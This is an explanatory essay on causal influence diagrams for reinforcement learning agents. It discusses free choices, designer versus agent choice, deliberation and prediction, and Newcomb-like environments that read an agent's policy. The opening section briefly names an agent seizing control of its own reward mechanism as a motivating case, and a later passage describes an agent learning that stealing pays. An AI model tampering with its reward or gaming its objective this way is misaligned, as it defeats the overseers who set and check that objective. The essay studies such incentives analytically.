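# Which variables count as free choices in causal graphs of reinforcement learning agents

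## What a causal graph of a reinforcement learning agent contains

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on its environment, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. A causal graph of such an agent is a diagram with a node for each quantity in the process and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.

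Researchers draw these graphs to work out what an agent would have reason to do, ideally before anyone builds it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to find from the graph alone which quantities an agent may have reason to observe or control. One motivating case is a reinforcement learning agent that takes direct control of its own reward mechanism. The results depend on which variables the analyst treats as free choices.

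### The loop and its graph

One example is a controller that decides once a day whether to water a greenhouse bed. The world state Wₜ on day t is either dry or wet soil. A moisture sensor turns Wₜ into an observation Oₜ. The controller combines Oₜ with its stored memory to form a new memory state Mₜ, then uses Mₜ to choose an action Aₜ, which is either to open or to shut the valve. The soil state and the action together produce the next day's soil state, Wₜ₊₁, and the process repeats.

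Four rules describe the process. Each is a conditional distribution, meaning that it gives the probability of every value of one variable for every combination of values of the variables behind the bar:

- σ(Oₜ | Wₜ), the sensor: how likely each reading is for dry and for wet soil.
- q(Mₜ | Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ), the memory update: what the software keeps of a new reading.
- π(Aₜ | Mₜ), the policy: when the software opens the valve.
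- p(Wₜ₊₁ | Wₜ, Aₜ), the dynamics of the world: how soil dries out or takes up water.

The process also needs an initial memory and a distribution for the first state of the soil. The reward is a function R(Wₜ, Aₜ) of the state and the action, and the agent's overall score is the sum R(W₁, A₁) + … + R(Wₙ, Aₙ). The agent need not observe the reward. For example, a grower can score the controller by the state of the plants while the controller receives only moisture readings. The controller then learns about its score only to the extent that the readings carry information about it.

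The graph has an arrow to each variable in front of a bar from every variable behind that bar. The variables behind the bar are called its parents. If each letter had only one node, the arrows would form a cycle from soil to reading to memory to valve and back to soil, which a causal graph may not contain. Giving each day its own nodes removes the cycle. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* similarly unrolls the mutual dependence of prices and quantities in a market into a sequence over time.

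The missing arrows matter as much as the drawn ones. No arrow runs directly from the soil to the memory, so any information the memory holds about the soil came through the sensor. No arrow runs directly from the memory to the soil, so the software can change the soil only through the valve. If the controller could also move its probe to a wetter corner, its readings would change but σ would not, because the probe's position is part of the state of the world and σ already covers every position.

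Everitt and colleagues keep the graph apart from the model. The graph fixes only who influences whom. A model adds a finite set of values for each variable and a conditional distribution for each variable given its parents, and multiplying these distributions gives the probability of any complete course of events. For the greenhouse, after the starting point, every day contributes the factor

σ(oₜ | wₜ) · q(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, oₜ) · π(aₜ | mₜ) · p(wₜ₊₁ | wₜ, aₜ).

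This product implies that if you know both Wₜ and Mₜ, information about earlier days does not help you forecast later ones. This is the Markov property. It is a weaker assumption than it looks, because even if a process depends on more than its current state, you can in principle make it Markov by including the past in that state, as Schulte and Poupart (2024) point out in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*.

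A test called d-separation extends the idea to any set of variables. It shows, from the arrows alone, whether one variable can carry information about another once some others are known. Information can travel along a path with or against the arrows, and each node in the middle of the path either lets it through or blocks it. In a chain (X → Y → Z) or a fork (X ← Y → Z), knowing Y blocks it, while a collider (X → Y ← Z) blocks it until Y or a descendant of Y is known. In Shachter's example, a visitor starts sneezing at a friend's house. A cold and a cat allergy are unrelated, but both cause sneezing, so once she sneezes, scratches on the furniture (a sign of a cat) make a cold less likely.

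Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is closed. In the greenhouse, today's memory and today's soil are d-separated given yesterday's memory and today's reading. This is the exact form of the earlier remark about the missing arrow.

Two variables that are d-separated in the graph are independent whatever the model's probabilities are. If they are not d-separated, some choice of probabilities makes them dependent, but they may still be independent under the actual ones. In Shachter's example, a player wins a prize if two fair coins match. Arrows run from both coins to the prize, but seeing only one coin doesn't change her chance of winning.

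### Seeing a variable and setting it

So far the arrows have only organised probabilities, so their direction has been partly a matter of convenience. Direction matters more in a causal graph, as Shachter's two drawings of a fuel tank and its gauge show. One has an arrow from tank to gauge, the other has an arrow from gauge to tank, and with suitable numbers both give exactly the same probabilities. But forcing the needle to "full" does not put fuel in the tank, and only the drawing with the arrow from tank to gauge represents this correctly. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 11.1*, define an intervention as a change to a variable's value by some mechanism outside the model, and a causal model as one that predicts the effects of interventions.

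The notation for an intervention is do(X = x). Computing its effect means deleting the factor for X from the product of distributions and setting X = x in the other factors, which otherwise stay the same. This removes every arrow into X from the graph. Conditioning on X = x keeps all the factors and discards the cases in which X has some other value, so X remains evidence about its causes.

Schulte and Poupart give a sports example in which the two differ. Fair coin flips determine whether the player is healthy, whether the goalkeeper is healthy and whether the player is close to the goal. The player shoots exactly when healthy and close. A shot goes in exactly when the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is not healthy. A coach can see that the player is close but has no information about either person's health.

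Suppose the coach sees a player shoot. Only healthy players choose to shoot, so this player must be healthy, and the chance of a goal is the chance that the goalkeeper is unwell, which is 1/2. If the coach instead orders the shot, the order cuts the arrow from health to shooting, so the shot is no longer evidence of health. A goal then requires both a healthy player and an unwell goalkeeper, so its chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, half that of a shot the player chose to take from the same spot.

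The discrepancy disappears for anyone who can observe the player's health. For a healthy player close to the goal, the answer is 1/2 either way. Schulte and Poupart prove more generally that, given the values of all of a variable's parents, conditioning on the variable and intervening on it yield the same probabilities. They also argue that this normally applies to an agent learning from its own actions, since it has access to their causes, but may not apply to an agent learning from records of somebody else's behaviour. In the greenhouse, the valve's only parent is the controller's memory. An engineer with a log of the memory can estimate the effect of opening the valve from plain frequencies, but a visitor who sees only valves and soil will just notice that open valves go with dry beds.

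### Decision nodes and free choices

In the loop as described, π has a definite form, so the graph can be used to predict what a particular controller will do. Asking what a controller *should* do requires a different kind of node, which comes from the influence diagrams of decision analysis. A group at the Stanford Research Institute first used these diagrams in 1973, in a study of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011, *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*). *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), a reprint of the pioneering paper, presents the diagram as a formal description that computers can process and people of any technical background can follow.

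An influence diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes carry probability distributions, like the nodes of an ordinary causal graph. Decision nodes represent choices, and utility nodes (called value nodes in the older literature) represent what the decisions are meant to maximize. The meaning of an arrow depends on the kind of node it points to. Bielza and colleagues use the standard example of an oil prospector who may pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill. The arrow from the volume of oil to the seismic result represents a probabilistic dependence, and the arrow from the volume of oil to the payoff means that the payoff is a function of the volume. The arrow from the seismic result to the drilling decision means only that the prospector will know the result when he decides, and it does not commit him to any particular response. In a *causal* influence diagram, the version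 that Everitt and colleagues use, every arrow must also reflect cause and effect, which much of the older literature does not require.

The decision node is where the model has a deliberate gap. A causal influence diagram assigns a conditional distribution to every node except the decisions. Until somebody supplies a policy, the question "how likely is the valve to open?" has no answer. Once there is a policy π, the diagram becomes an ordinary probabilistic model, and π has a value, the expected sum of the utility nodes:

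V(π) = E[ΣU | π].

A single day in the greenhouse shows how a policy fills the gap. Suppose the soil is dry with probability 0.4, the sensor is right 90% of the time, and the memory stores the reading. The utility is 1 if the controller waters dry soil or leaves wet soil alone, and 0 otherwise. A policy that always opens the valve has the value 0.4, and one that never opens it has the value 0.6. Opening the valve only when the reading is "dry" has the value 0.9, so an analyst who searches over policies will choose this one. Under it, the valve opens with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

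A free choice in these graphs is a quantity that an analyst varies and optimises over, instead of fixing it or giving it a probability. In the calculation just done, π is a free choice, but the state of the soil, the sensor's accuracy and the utility function are not. The definition makes no claim about free will, and the controller may be a few lines of deterministic code. The same variable can be a free choice in one graph and not in another. In Shachter's medical example, treatment is a decision in the patient's diagram and an uncertain event in the diagram of the health care provider who offers the screening test. A plain causal graph can describe a system as a mechanism, and an influence diagram can describe the same system as something that pursues a goal. Everitt and colleagues compare these two kinds of graph to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the physical stance and the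 intentional stance.

Whether a variable is a free choice does not depend on whether it has parents in the graph. In the sports example, the goalkeeper's health has no parents, but nobody in the model chooses it. The decision about the valve is a free choice even though it has a parent, the memory, and the policies searched over above are ways of responding to that parent. Free choices and variables without parents are easy to confuse because both seem to come from outside the model. Everitt and colleagues write that decisions are made "exogenously to the model", and in other settings "exogenous" means that a variable has no causes in the graph.

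The do notation can also cause confusion, because one can write do(X = x) for any variable in a causal graph, whether or not the agent can set it. Schulte and Poupart say this explicitly: their model predicts what would follow from injuring the player or ensuring that the attack ends in a goal, but this does not mean the player has those options. An intervention is a hypothetical change whose effects the model predicts. A free choice also requires the analysis to search through the alternatives and keep the best. An analyst who treated every variable open to intervention as a free choice would advise the player to set the score directly, which the player cannot do.

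Other variables are random or unknown. The greenhouse controller, for example, does not know whether the soil is dry. If the analyst optimised over the soil as well as the policy, the best combination would be dry soil with the valve always open. That combination has a perfect value of 1, but it doesn't help a grower whose bed may be wet. An unknown variable therefore needs a probability. So does an unknown *rule*, such as how fast the bed dries out. Everitt and colleagues add a hidden node Θ that determines the rule, with a prior probability for each of its values and no arrow from Θ to any decision. The agent can learn about Θ from what it observes, but neither the agent nor the analyst chooses its value. Randomness does not rule out a free choice, however, because a policy that opens the valve at random can still have a chosen probability of doing so, such as 0.3.

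As that last case shows, the thing that varies is often a rule and not the value of a node. Neither π nor q nor σ nor p appears as a node in the greenhouse graph; each is the distribution attached to one. (Some later graphs do draw the rules as nodes in their own right, under the name of mechanism variables.)

Two of the four rules usually travel together. What the controller meets of the outside world is a stream of readings that depends on what it has done, and the environment, μ, is the rule for that stream: the probability of each next observation, given the history of observations and actions so far. It combines σ and p with the starting distribution of the world. Writing h for the history up to the current observation and a for the action that follows,

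μ(o′ | h, a) = Σ P(w | h) · p(w′ | w, a) · σ(o′ | w′),

where the sum runs over the current state w and the next state w′. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* assembles the environment from the same pieces (a transition rule, an observation rule and an initial distribution) and keeps the reward function separate.

After a first reading of "dry", the soil is dry with probability 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86. Suppose the valve stays shut, dry soil stays dry, and wet soil dries out overnight with probability 0.2. The soil is then dry the next day with probability 0.89, and the sensor reads "dry" with probability 0.81, which is the value of μ for this history and action. Neither the soil's state nor the policy appears in the final statement. The policy isn't needed because the controller acts only on its memory, so its choice of actions provides no evidence about the soil beyond the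 readings. Changing π changes how likely each history is, but not the probabilities μ assigns after it.

The loop therefore consists of an environment μ, a memory update q, a policy π and a reward. In the greenhouse calculation, varying only π gave 0.9. Varying σ as well would have allowed a perfect sensor and given 1, with the same arrows in the graph. Because the arrows don't show which of these rules the analysis may vary, whoever draws the graph has to specify that too.

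## Deciding whose choice the graph describes: the designer's or the agent's

The rules that are open to choice depend on who is choosing. An engineer who writes the greenhouse controller's software can change both what it remembers and when it opens the valve. Once the controller is running, it can only respond to the memory it has. A modeller must therefore decide whose choice the graph describes before marking anything in it as free.

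### The designer as chooser

*The Bayesian Agent* (royf, 2012), a post in a series on LessWrong, describes a reinforcement learning agent as two rules, the memory update q (the "inference policy") and the "action policy" π. In this series, the designer chooses both rules, while the laws of physics fix the sensor σ and the dynamics p. The agent chooses neither q nor π, because it consists of them and has no separate part that could choose them.

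If the designer is the one choosing, the designer's preference over outcomes must be rational, but the agent's behaviour may look irrational. A preference is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense if it ranks gambles by their expected utility, for some utility function. A space agency can have a consistent preference about what a rover should do, even if the rover its engineers build only roughly does it. An animal has no designer, but evolutionary fitness can take the place of the designer's preference.

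Two more assumptions lead towards the sum of rewards used for the greenhouse. First, the designer cares about states of the world and actions, and never about the memory for its own sake. For example, a program that forecasts the stock market accurately has no value to the designer until it invests well or reports to someone who does. Second, the designer's preference over the remaining steps doesn't depend on what has happened so far. The utility uₜ from step t onwards then depends only on Wₜ, Aₜ and the expected value of uₜ₊₁. Writing it as R(Wₜ, Aₜ) + E(uₜ₊₁) gives the sum of rewards, but this additive form is a further assumption.

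The designer can also use knowledge that the agent lacks. For royf the ideal memory is the Bayesian belief Bₜ(w), the probability that the world is in state w given all the readings so far. It keeps everything the readings reveal about the current state and discards the rest. The rule for updating it is

Bₜ₊₁(w′) ∝ σ(oₜ₊₁ | w′) · Σ Bₜ(w) · π(a | Bₜ) · p(w′ | w, a),

where the sum runs over states w and actions a, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. A commenter, Richard Kennaway, objected that the agent has only its observations and does not know σ or p. In reply, royf pointed out that the designer uses σ and p to build the update rule, so the agent need not be "aware" of them. Engineers know the gravity on Mars and can build a rover around it, whereas the rover may have to measure the wind at its landing site for itself. Kennaway's objection would succeed if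 the agent had to work out its own q. The formula also contains π, so a designer who changes the policy may have to change the memory rule as well.

### A coin, a sensor and a memory

A small example shows how the possible gain depends on who is choosing. Let W be the result of a fair coin toss. A sensor reports W with 80% accuracy, and one step later the agent has to guess W from memory alone. A correct guess has utility 1 and a wrong guess has utility 0, so a policy's value is its success rate.

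If the memory keeps the reading, the best policy is to repeat it, which succeeds with probability 0.8. If the memory rule is fixed to forget, the memory carries no information about the coin, so every policy succeeds with probability 0.5. royf describes these as the two extremes for q, with a rock close to the forgetful one. Between them, if the memory keeps the reading with probability k and otherwise stores a random side, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.8k + 0.5(1 − k), or 0.5 + 0.3k. With a perfect sensor and a memory that keeps the reading, the best policy would succeed with probability 1.

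A badly designed agent that forgets every reading and always guesses heads succeeds half the time. The table gives the best success rate an analyst can find by varying some of the rules and leaving the others as they are.

| Free | Fixed | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π | forgetful memory, 80% sensor | 0.5 |
| q | "always heads" policy, 80% sensor | 0.5 |
| σ | forgetful memory, "always heads" policy | 0.5 |
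| σ and π | forgetful memory | 0.5 |
| q and π | 80% sensor | 0.8 |
| σ, q and π | none of the three | 1 |

An analyst who asks whether the running agent could choose better will treat only π as a free choice, and will find no improvement, because with an empty memory always guessing heads is as good as any other policy. A designer who treats both q and π as free choices will find a gain of 0.3. Changing either one alone gains nothing, because a better memory doesn't help a policy that ignores it, and a better policy can't recover information the memory has lost.

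Freeing q can also make up for a fault in π. Suppose π is fixed to guess the opposite of what the memory holds. If the memory stores each reading unchanged, the agent succeeds only 20% of the time. A designer who can change only q can make the memory store the opposite of each reading, which brings the success rate back to 80%.

Only someone who can change the sensor can gain the last 0.2. If physics fixes σ, nobody can change it. When engineers choose the hardware, a graph can represent their choice by adding a variable D for the model of sensor and writing the rule as σ(O | W, D). Physics fixes how accurate each model is, and the buyer chooses D. A perfect sensor that costs less than 0.2 in units of utility is worth buying for an agent that remembers the sensor's readings, but it is never worth buying for the forgetful agent.

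### The agent as chooser

In a causal influence diagram, the agent chooses the policy, and the designer's choices come earlier. Everitt and colleagues point out that different algorithms and training methods can lead to different diagrams, which a designer can compare to find an algorithm that gives the agent better incentives. Their running example is a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The agent chooses the rule that turns step counts into recommendations. The objective (fitness) and the information the system receives (a step count from a tracker, not the physical activity itself) are part of the diagram before the agent chooses anything.

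The designer then affects the agent's behaviour only indirectly, through an objective that may not match what the designer wants. Suppose the designer of the coin-guessing agent wants correct guesses, but the objective gives a reward of 5 for a correct "heads" and only 1 for a correct "tails". After a reading of "tails", the coin still shows heads with probability 0.2, so guessing heads has an expected reward of 0.2 × 5 = 1, while guessing tails has 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The agent does best to guess heads after either reading, which earns it 2.5 on average, against 2.4 for repeating the reading. It is then right only half the time, although its memory is sound and its policy is optimal for its objective.

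This failure cannot happen in a model where the designer picks π directly, since the designer would pick the policy that repeats the reading. When the agent chooses π, each objective R has a policy π_R that maximizes the agent's expected reward, and the designer looks for the R whose π_R best serves the designer's own preference. In practice, the designer gets from R to a policy by training the agent, which may not produce π_R exactly.

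Dennett's physical and intentional stances, which Everitt and colleagues link to causal graphs and influence diagrams, help distinguish the designer's choice from the agent's. Treating the designer as the chooser means taking the intentional stance towards the designer and the physical stance towards the agent, as a mechanism that follows certain rules. A causal influence diagram takes the intentional stance towards the agent. Both models give the same best policy if the designer gives the agent exactly their own preference and the memory rule is the same in both. The best policies can differ when the objectives differ, or when the designer can change something the agent cannot.

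### Choices that have causes

The choice has causes whether the designer or the agent makes it. The agent's guess depends on its memory, its policy depends on how engineers built it, and the engineers had reasons for building it that way. Calling any of these choices free can therefore seem inconsistent.

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues say that an agent needs a set of options, and that there must be a sense in which its decision could go either way. Following Dennett, they call this "degrees of freedom". The decision may still have causes, and other people may be able to predict it. In their example, Mr Jones can turn on his garden sprinkler or leave it off, so a random variable with two possible outcomes can represent his decision.

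Some causal influences on a choice are a sign of agency. Mr Jones waters the lawn because watering makes the grass green, and if somebody replaced the grass with a type that needs less water, he would probably water less. MacDermott and colleagues regard this kind of adaptation as the most important feature of a goal-directed agent. They also note that agency depends on which variables the model includes. If the sprinkler broke, Mr Jones would have no agency in a model containing only the sprinkler and the grass, even though he could still walk around the garden.

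In *Causality*, Judea Pearl draws a related distinction between an act and an action. An act is a choice seen from outside, as the result of someone's beliefs, character and surroundings, so observers can predict it and use it as evidence about its causes. An action is a choice seen from inside, as an option whose consequences somebody is still comparing. In the earlier sports example, a shot that the player decides to take is an act, and it shows the coach that the player is healthy. If the coach is instead considering whether to order the shot, it is an action and shows nothing about the player's health. In a graph, an act is an ordinary node with all its incoming arrows, while an action is a decision or an intervention.

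### Predicting one's own choice

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that someone deliberating about a choice should not assign probabilities to their own options, even if an observer can. Ledwig's *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory* quotes Spohn's principle that an adequate quantitative decision model "must not explicitly or implicitly contain any subjective probabilities for acts". Causal influence diagrams follow this principle by definition, since they assign a distribution to every node except the decisions.

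In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues for the same conclusion using bets. To apply the argument to the coin example, suppose the agent remembers "heads", so that guessing heads is worth 0.8 and guessing tails 0.2. Before it guesses, someone offers it a bet that pays S if it guesses heads, at a price P. The agent controls its guess, so it can choose either guess, with or without the bet. Guessing heads with the bet is worth 0.8 + S − P, which is more than guessing heads without it whenever P is below S. The agent should therefore pay any price up to the full stake S.

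If the highest acceptable price, divided by the stake, measures the agent's degree of belief, then the agent is certain that it will guess heads. Levi also holds that a person choosing must see an option as a serious possibility. An agent that is certain it will guess heads then has only one option, so the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. To avoid this, Levi denies that deliberators should assign probabilities to their own options.

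The argument depends on treating betting rates as degrees of belief, as Levi says. That is a strong assumption here, as a bet on the worse guess shows. The agent should pay a price P for a bet with stake S on its own guess of tails if 0.2 + S − P is more than 0.8, so P must be below S − 0.6. The highest acceptable price is then 40% of a stake of 1 but 70% of a stake of 2, and for stakes below 0.6 the agent should not pay anything. A degree of belief should not vary with the stake like this. The offer gives the agent a new reason to guess tails, so its willingness to bet does not measure what it expected to do before the offer.

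The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz raised a different objection, that being willing to take the bet and guess heads does not imply being willing to take the bet on its own. Levi replies that someone who can accept or refuse the bet but has no control over the guess is not deliberating about the guess, and may well assign it a probability. He also concedes that a deliberator could hold probabilities for the options without contradiction, as long as the probabilities are not used to calculate expected values, but he considers such probabilities useless for deliberation.

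In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the thesis altogether. He disputes many of the main arguments for it and proposes several theoretical uses for probabilities of one's own options. He also points out that the thesis has large consequences for probability theory. The usual definition of the probability of B given A divides the probability of A and B by the probability of A. If "I guess heads" has no probability, this formula cannot give the probability of winning if I guess heads. Levi's preferred theories avoid the problem by starting from the probabilities of consequences given each option.

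Part of the dispute is about what the thesis is. Vavova, replying to Hájek, states it as the claim that when you are deciding what to do, it is not rational to consider evidence about what you are likely to do. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers a related thesis about prediction in general, that if an agent is free to choose, its action cannot always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if it does not choose at random. For example, suppose an agent always does the opposite of any forecast it hears. A forecaster who has to announce the forecast to this agent will always be wrong, although one who does not announce it can be right.

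Liu and Price (2018) argue in *Deliberation and Prediction* that the disagreement is largely about terminology, or depends on the model. This seems right for causal graphs. Levi himself notes that the same proposition can describe an act in one decision problem and a state of the world in another. In the coin example, the guess has no probability until a policy is chosen. If the policy is to repeat a remembered reading, an analyst can then calculate that the agent guesses heads half the time.

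The probabilities inside a random policy do not break Spohn's rule either, because they are part of the option itself, not an estimate of how likely the chooser is to adopt it.

A modeller can also represent both viewpoints together. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn uses "reflexive" decision models, which show how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its actions. The ordinary decision model describes those beliefs and desires, and the reflexive model treats that whole decision situation as a cause.

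### When an action counts as an intervention

Someone deciding what to do needs causal information as well as a good forecast. In *Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation*, Ismael points out that preventing bad breath is not an effective way to prevent cancer, because bad breath does not cause cancer. Causal graphs provide this information through interventions, but not every choice is an intervention on the variable it is meant to change. The intervention do(X = x) sets X exactly and leaves the other mechanisms alone, while real choices often fail to set X exactly and also change other mechanisms.

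In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) ask what would justify treating the two as the same. They imagine an author deciding whether to write romance or science fiction. A causal graph learned from sales data contains a book's sales, its genre as judged by the bookseller, and the average sales of the author's earlier books. According to the graph, setting the genre to romance raises expected sales. But the author can only sit down to write a romance, perhaps with no experience of writing one, and the bookseller sets the genre much later. The author could even trick the bookseller's algorithm into labelling an obvious science fiction novel as romance, and nobody would expect the graph to predict that book's sales.

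Body mass index raises the same difficulty. People can lower it by diet or by surgery, and the two methods may affect health differently even if the final index is the same. Pearl holds that a model cannot predict an action's effects unless somebody specifies which variables the action affects and how. Johnston and colleagues find this too strict. A new diet also changes which supermarket aisles a person walks down, and nobody needs to rule out every such side effect before predicting that losing weight will improve health.

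They start instead from a decision model, which gives a probability distribution over outcomes for each option but, as Spohn would require, no probabilities for the options themselves. The simplest way to connect past data to a new choice is to assume that the outcome depends on the input in the same way in both. In the author's example, sales would then depend on genre and past sales by the same rule in the data and in the author's future, whatever the author does.

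Under this assumption the author does not need full control of the genre, and the author's choice works as an imperfect intervention on it. Suppose that, for authors with the same past sales, romances sell 12,000 copies on average and science fiction novels sell 10,000. If an attempted romance has a 70% chance of ending up on the romance shelf and an attempted science fiction novel has a 10% chance, the expected sales are 11,400 for attempting a romance and 10,200 for attempting science fiction.

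The assumption is reasonable for a light switch or a function in a program, which people have engineered to respond regularly, but much less so for books. Johnston and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, an author with unlimited data on other people's books must ignore the sales of 999 of their own books when predicting sales of the next one. Most authors would rightly consider their own sales record relevant.

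They instead make an assumption they call precedent, which is that others have already done everything the decision maker can do, in whatever circumstances, and that the results are in the data. The data need not show who did what. They illustrate this with people who consulted dieticians, sports coaches, doctors or surgeons about their weight. If people with the same final body mass index have the same mortality whichever professional they saw, this suggests that the method of losing weight doesn't affect mortality. A newcomer can then treat their own weight loss as an intervention on body mass index.

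The inference can fail if comparing the groups doesn't reveal a difference between the methods. Suppose that, at the same final index, 5% of dieters and 9% of surgery patients die during the study. If 90% of the dieticians' clients diet and 10% have surgery, their mortality is 5.4%. If the proportions are reversed for the surgeons' clients, their mortality is 8.6%, and the difference between methods shows up in the data. But if both groups split evenly between diet and surgery, both have a mortality of 7%, and the method wrongly appears not to matter. To exclude such coincidences, Johnston and colleagues add a technical assumption, which they justify by the principle that separate causal mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other. They prove that precedent, this assumption and the observed independence together justify treating the choice as an intervention.

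The theorem needs exact independence, but real data can only show approximate independence. It also relies on unobserved variables with a suitable causal structure, which may not exist in a given case. Johnston and colleagues suggest testing the idea on problems where both observational and experimental data are available.

One precaution when graphing a reinforcement learning agent is to use something the agent reliably controls as the decision node. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) proposes that an agent's options should contain no information the agent is unsure of, although this can conflict with the need to distinguish all its available acts. The greenhouse controller can be sure of sending the command to open the valve, but the valve may jam. The command should therefore be the decision node, and the valve's position a chance node that depends on it.

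Marking the policy π as the designer's free choice implies that the designer can set it directly. In practice, engineers choose code, data and an objective, and the policy results from those choices. Representing their choice as do(π = π*) is safest when earlier systems, built the same way for similar conditions, have shown which policies result.

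## Choosing between single actions and whole policies

Once a modeller has settled who is choosing, they can represent the choice in two ways. They can make every action a decision node, so that the greenhouse graph has one decision about the valve on day 1, another on day 2, and so on. Or they can use a single decision node for the policy π, with an arrow to every action. The actions are then chance nodes whose probabilities are determined by π and the history so far.

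Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use a policy node. In their graph, the agent chooses π, and a separate node for the environment μ has an arrow to every observation. The probability of a history h is a product over all its turns i:

P(h | π, μ) = ∏ P(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, π) · P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, aᵢ, μ),

where aᵢ and oᵢ are the action and observation on turn i, and hᵢ₋₁ is the history before it. The policy appears only in the factors for actions, and the environment only in the factors for observations. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that a fixed list of actions is itself a very simple policy (take action aᵢ on turn i), so someone who chooses π can still choose any particular sequence of actions.

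### Why the two graphs usually agree

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the current state, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Suppose the greenhouse controller can see the soil itself and runs for two days. Opening the valve wets the soil, and keeping it shut leaves the soil as it was. Each day's reward is 1 if the soil is wet by the evening and 0 otherwise, minus 1.2 if the controller opened the valve. Overnight, wet soil dries out half the time and dry soil stays dry.

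With a decision node for each day, an analyst can work backwards from day 2. Opening the valve on dry soil that day earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the controller should leave it shut and earn 0. If the soil is wet, leaving the valve shut earns 1. On day 1, opening the valve on dry soil loses 0.2 but gives a 50% chance of wet soil the next morning, so opening it is worth −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, against 0 for leaving it shut. If the soil is already wet on day 1, leaving the valve shut is worth 1.5 and opening it 0.3. The controller should therefore open the valve only on day 1, and only if the soil is dry.

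With a policy node, the analyst compares complete rules. A deterministic policy specifies an action for dry soil and for wet soil on each of the two days, so there are 16 policies. Comparing all 16 gives the same answer and the same values, 0.3 from dry soil and 1.5 from wet soil.

The two methods agree because changing what the policy does at one point changes only one factor in the product above. The environment responds to each action exactly as before. If Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, then the policy's value in that state is

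V(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Q(s, a).

V(s) is the average of the Q values in state s, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. It therefore cannot exceed the largest Q value, and moving probability to a better action always increases it. For an optimal policy, V(s) equals the largest Q(s, a), which is the Bellman optimality equation. This argument assumes that the policy affects the environment only through the actions taken.

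Using separate decision nodes also assumes that the agent can tell its decision points apart, as it can in a Markov decision process. Suppose the controller has no memory and no clock, and earns 1 if the valve opens on exactly one of two days. With separate decision nodes, an optimal plan would be to open it on day 1 and not on day 2, which earns 1. But the controller can only open it with the same probability r on both days, which earns 2r(1 − r) on average, or 0.5 at best. A single policy node represents this limit correctly.

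### A predictor that reads the policy

The agreement ends if something in the environment responds to the policy itself. Suppose an agent can take either a closed box alone or both it and a second box worth 1. Beforehand, a predictor inspects the agent's program and works out x, the probability that the agent will take only the closed box. The predictor then puts 10 in the closed box with probability x and otherwise leaves it empty. It cannot foresee the result of the agent's random draw. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Taking only the closed box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing.

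In a graph with a decision node for the action, a chance node represents the content of the closed box, which is full with some fixed probability f. One-boxing is worth 10f and two-boxing is worth 10f + 1, so the agent should take both boxes whatever f is.

In a graph with a policy node, π has an arrow to the action and another to the box. The agent one-boxes with probability x and the box is full with probability x, so the expected value is

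V(x) = x · 10x + (1 − x) · (10x + 1) = 1 + 9x.

The best policy is x = 1, which is worth 10, while an agent that always two-boxes gets 1. Raising x lowers the expected payoff by 1 per unit through the action, because the agent gives up the second box more often, but raises it by 10 per unit through the prediction. The action graph includes the first effect but has no arrow for the second. The Bellman equation also fails, because the optimal policy is worth 10 but two-boxing under that policy would earn 11.

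Perfect predictors are rare, but the same structure can arise without one. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes an autonomous car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and the experiment favours careful driving. Once many such cars are on the road and people know that they avoid risks, drivers may cut them off more often. The experiment doesn't measure this effect, because it tests careful driving only on single days when other drivers don't know to expect it.

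*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, gives an example where experimenting encourages bad behaviour. An applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. A single unpredictable theft might go unpunished, so an agent that steals as an experiment may learn that stealing is rewarded. But an agent whose policy is to steal doesn't get the job. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies a broader class of environments, which can simulate the agent and respond to what it *would* do in situations that never arise.

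### What learning agents converge to

Bell and colleagues ask how ordinary learning algorithms behave when the environment responds to the policy. They define a *Newcomblike decision process* as a Markov decision process whose transitions and rewards may also depend on the policy. They study value-based learners, such as Q-learning, which estimate the expected return of each action in each state, update the estimates from experience and favour the actions with the highest estimates.

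The main results use an idea from philosophical decision theory. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes with positive probability is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. In the box example, two-boxing is worth 1 more than one-boxing at any fixed x, so a policy that ever takes one box is not strongly ratifiable. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to two-box every time, which is also the worst policy.

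Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner converges to any policy, that policy is strongly ratifiable in the states the learner keeps visiting. The theorem requires that, in the long run, the learner almost always takes an action it rates highest, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If a better action existed, a learner with accurate estimates would rate it higher and move towards it, so its policy could not have converged. A learner that meets these conditions therefore cannot converge to one-boxing.

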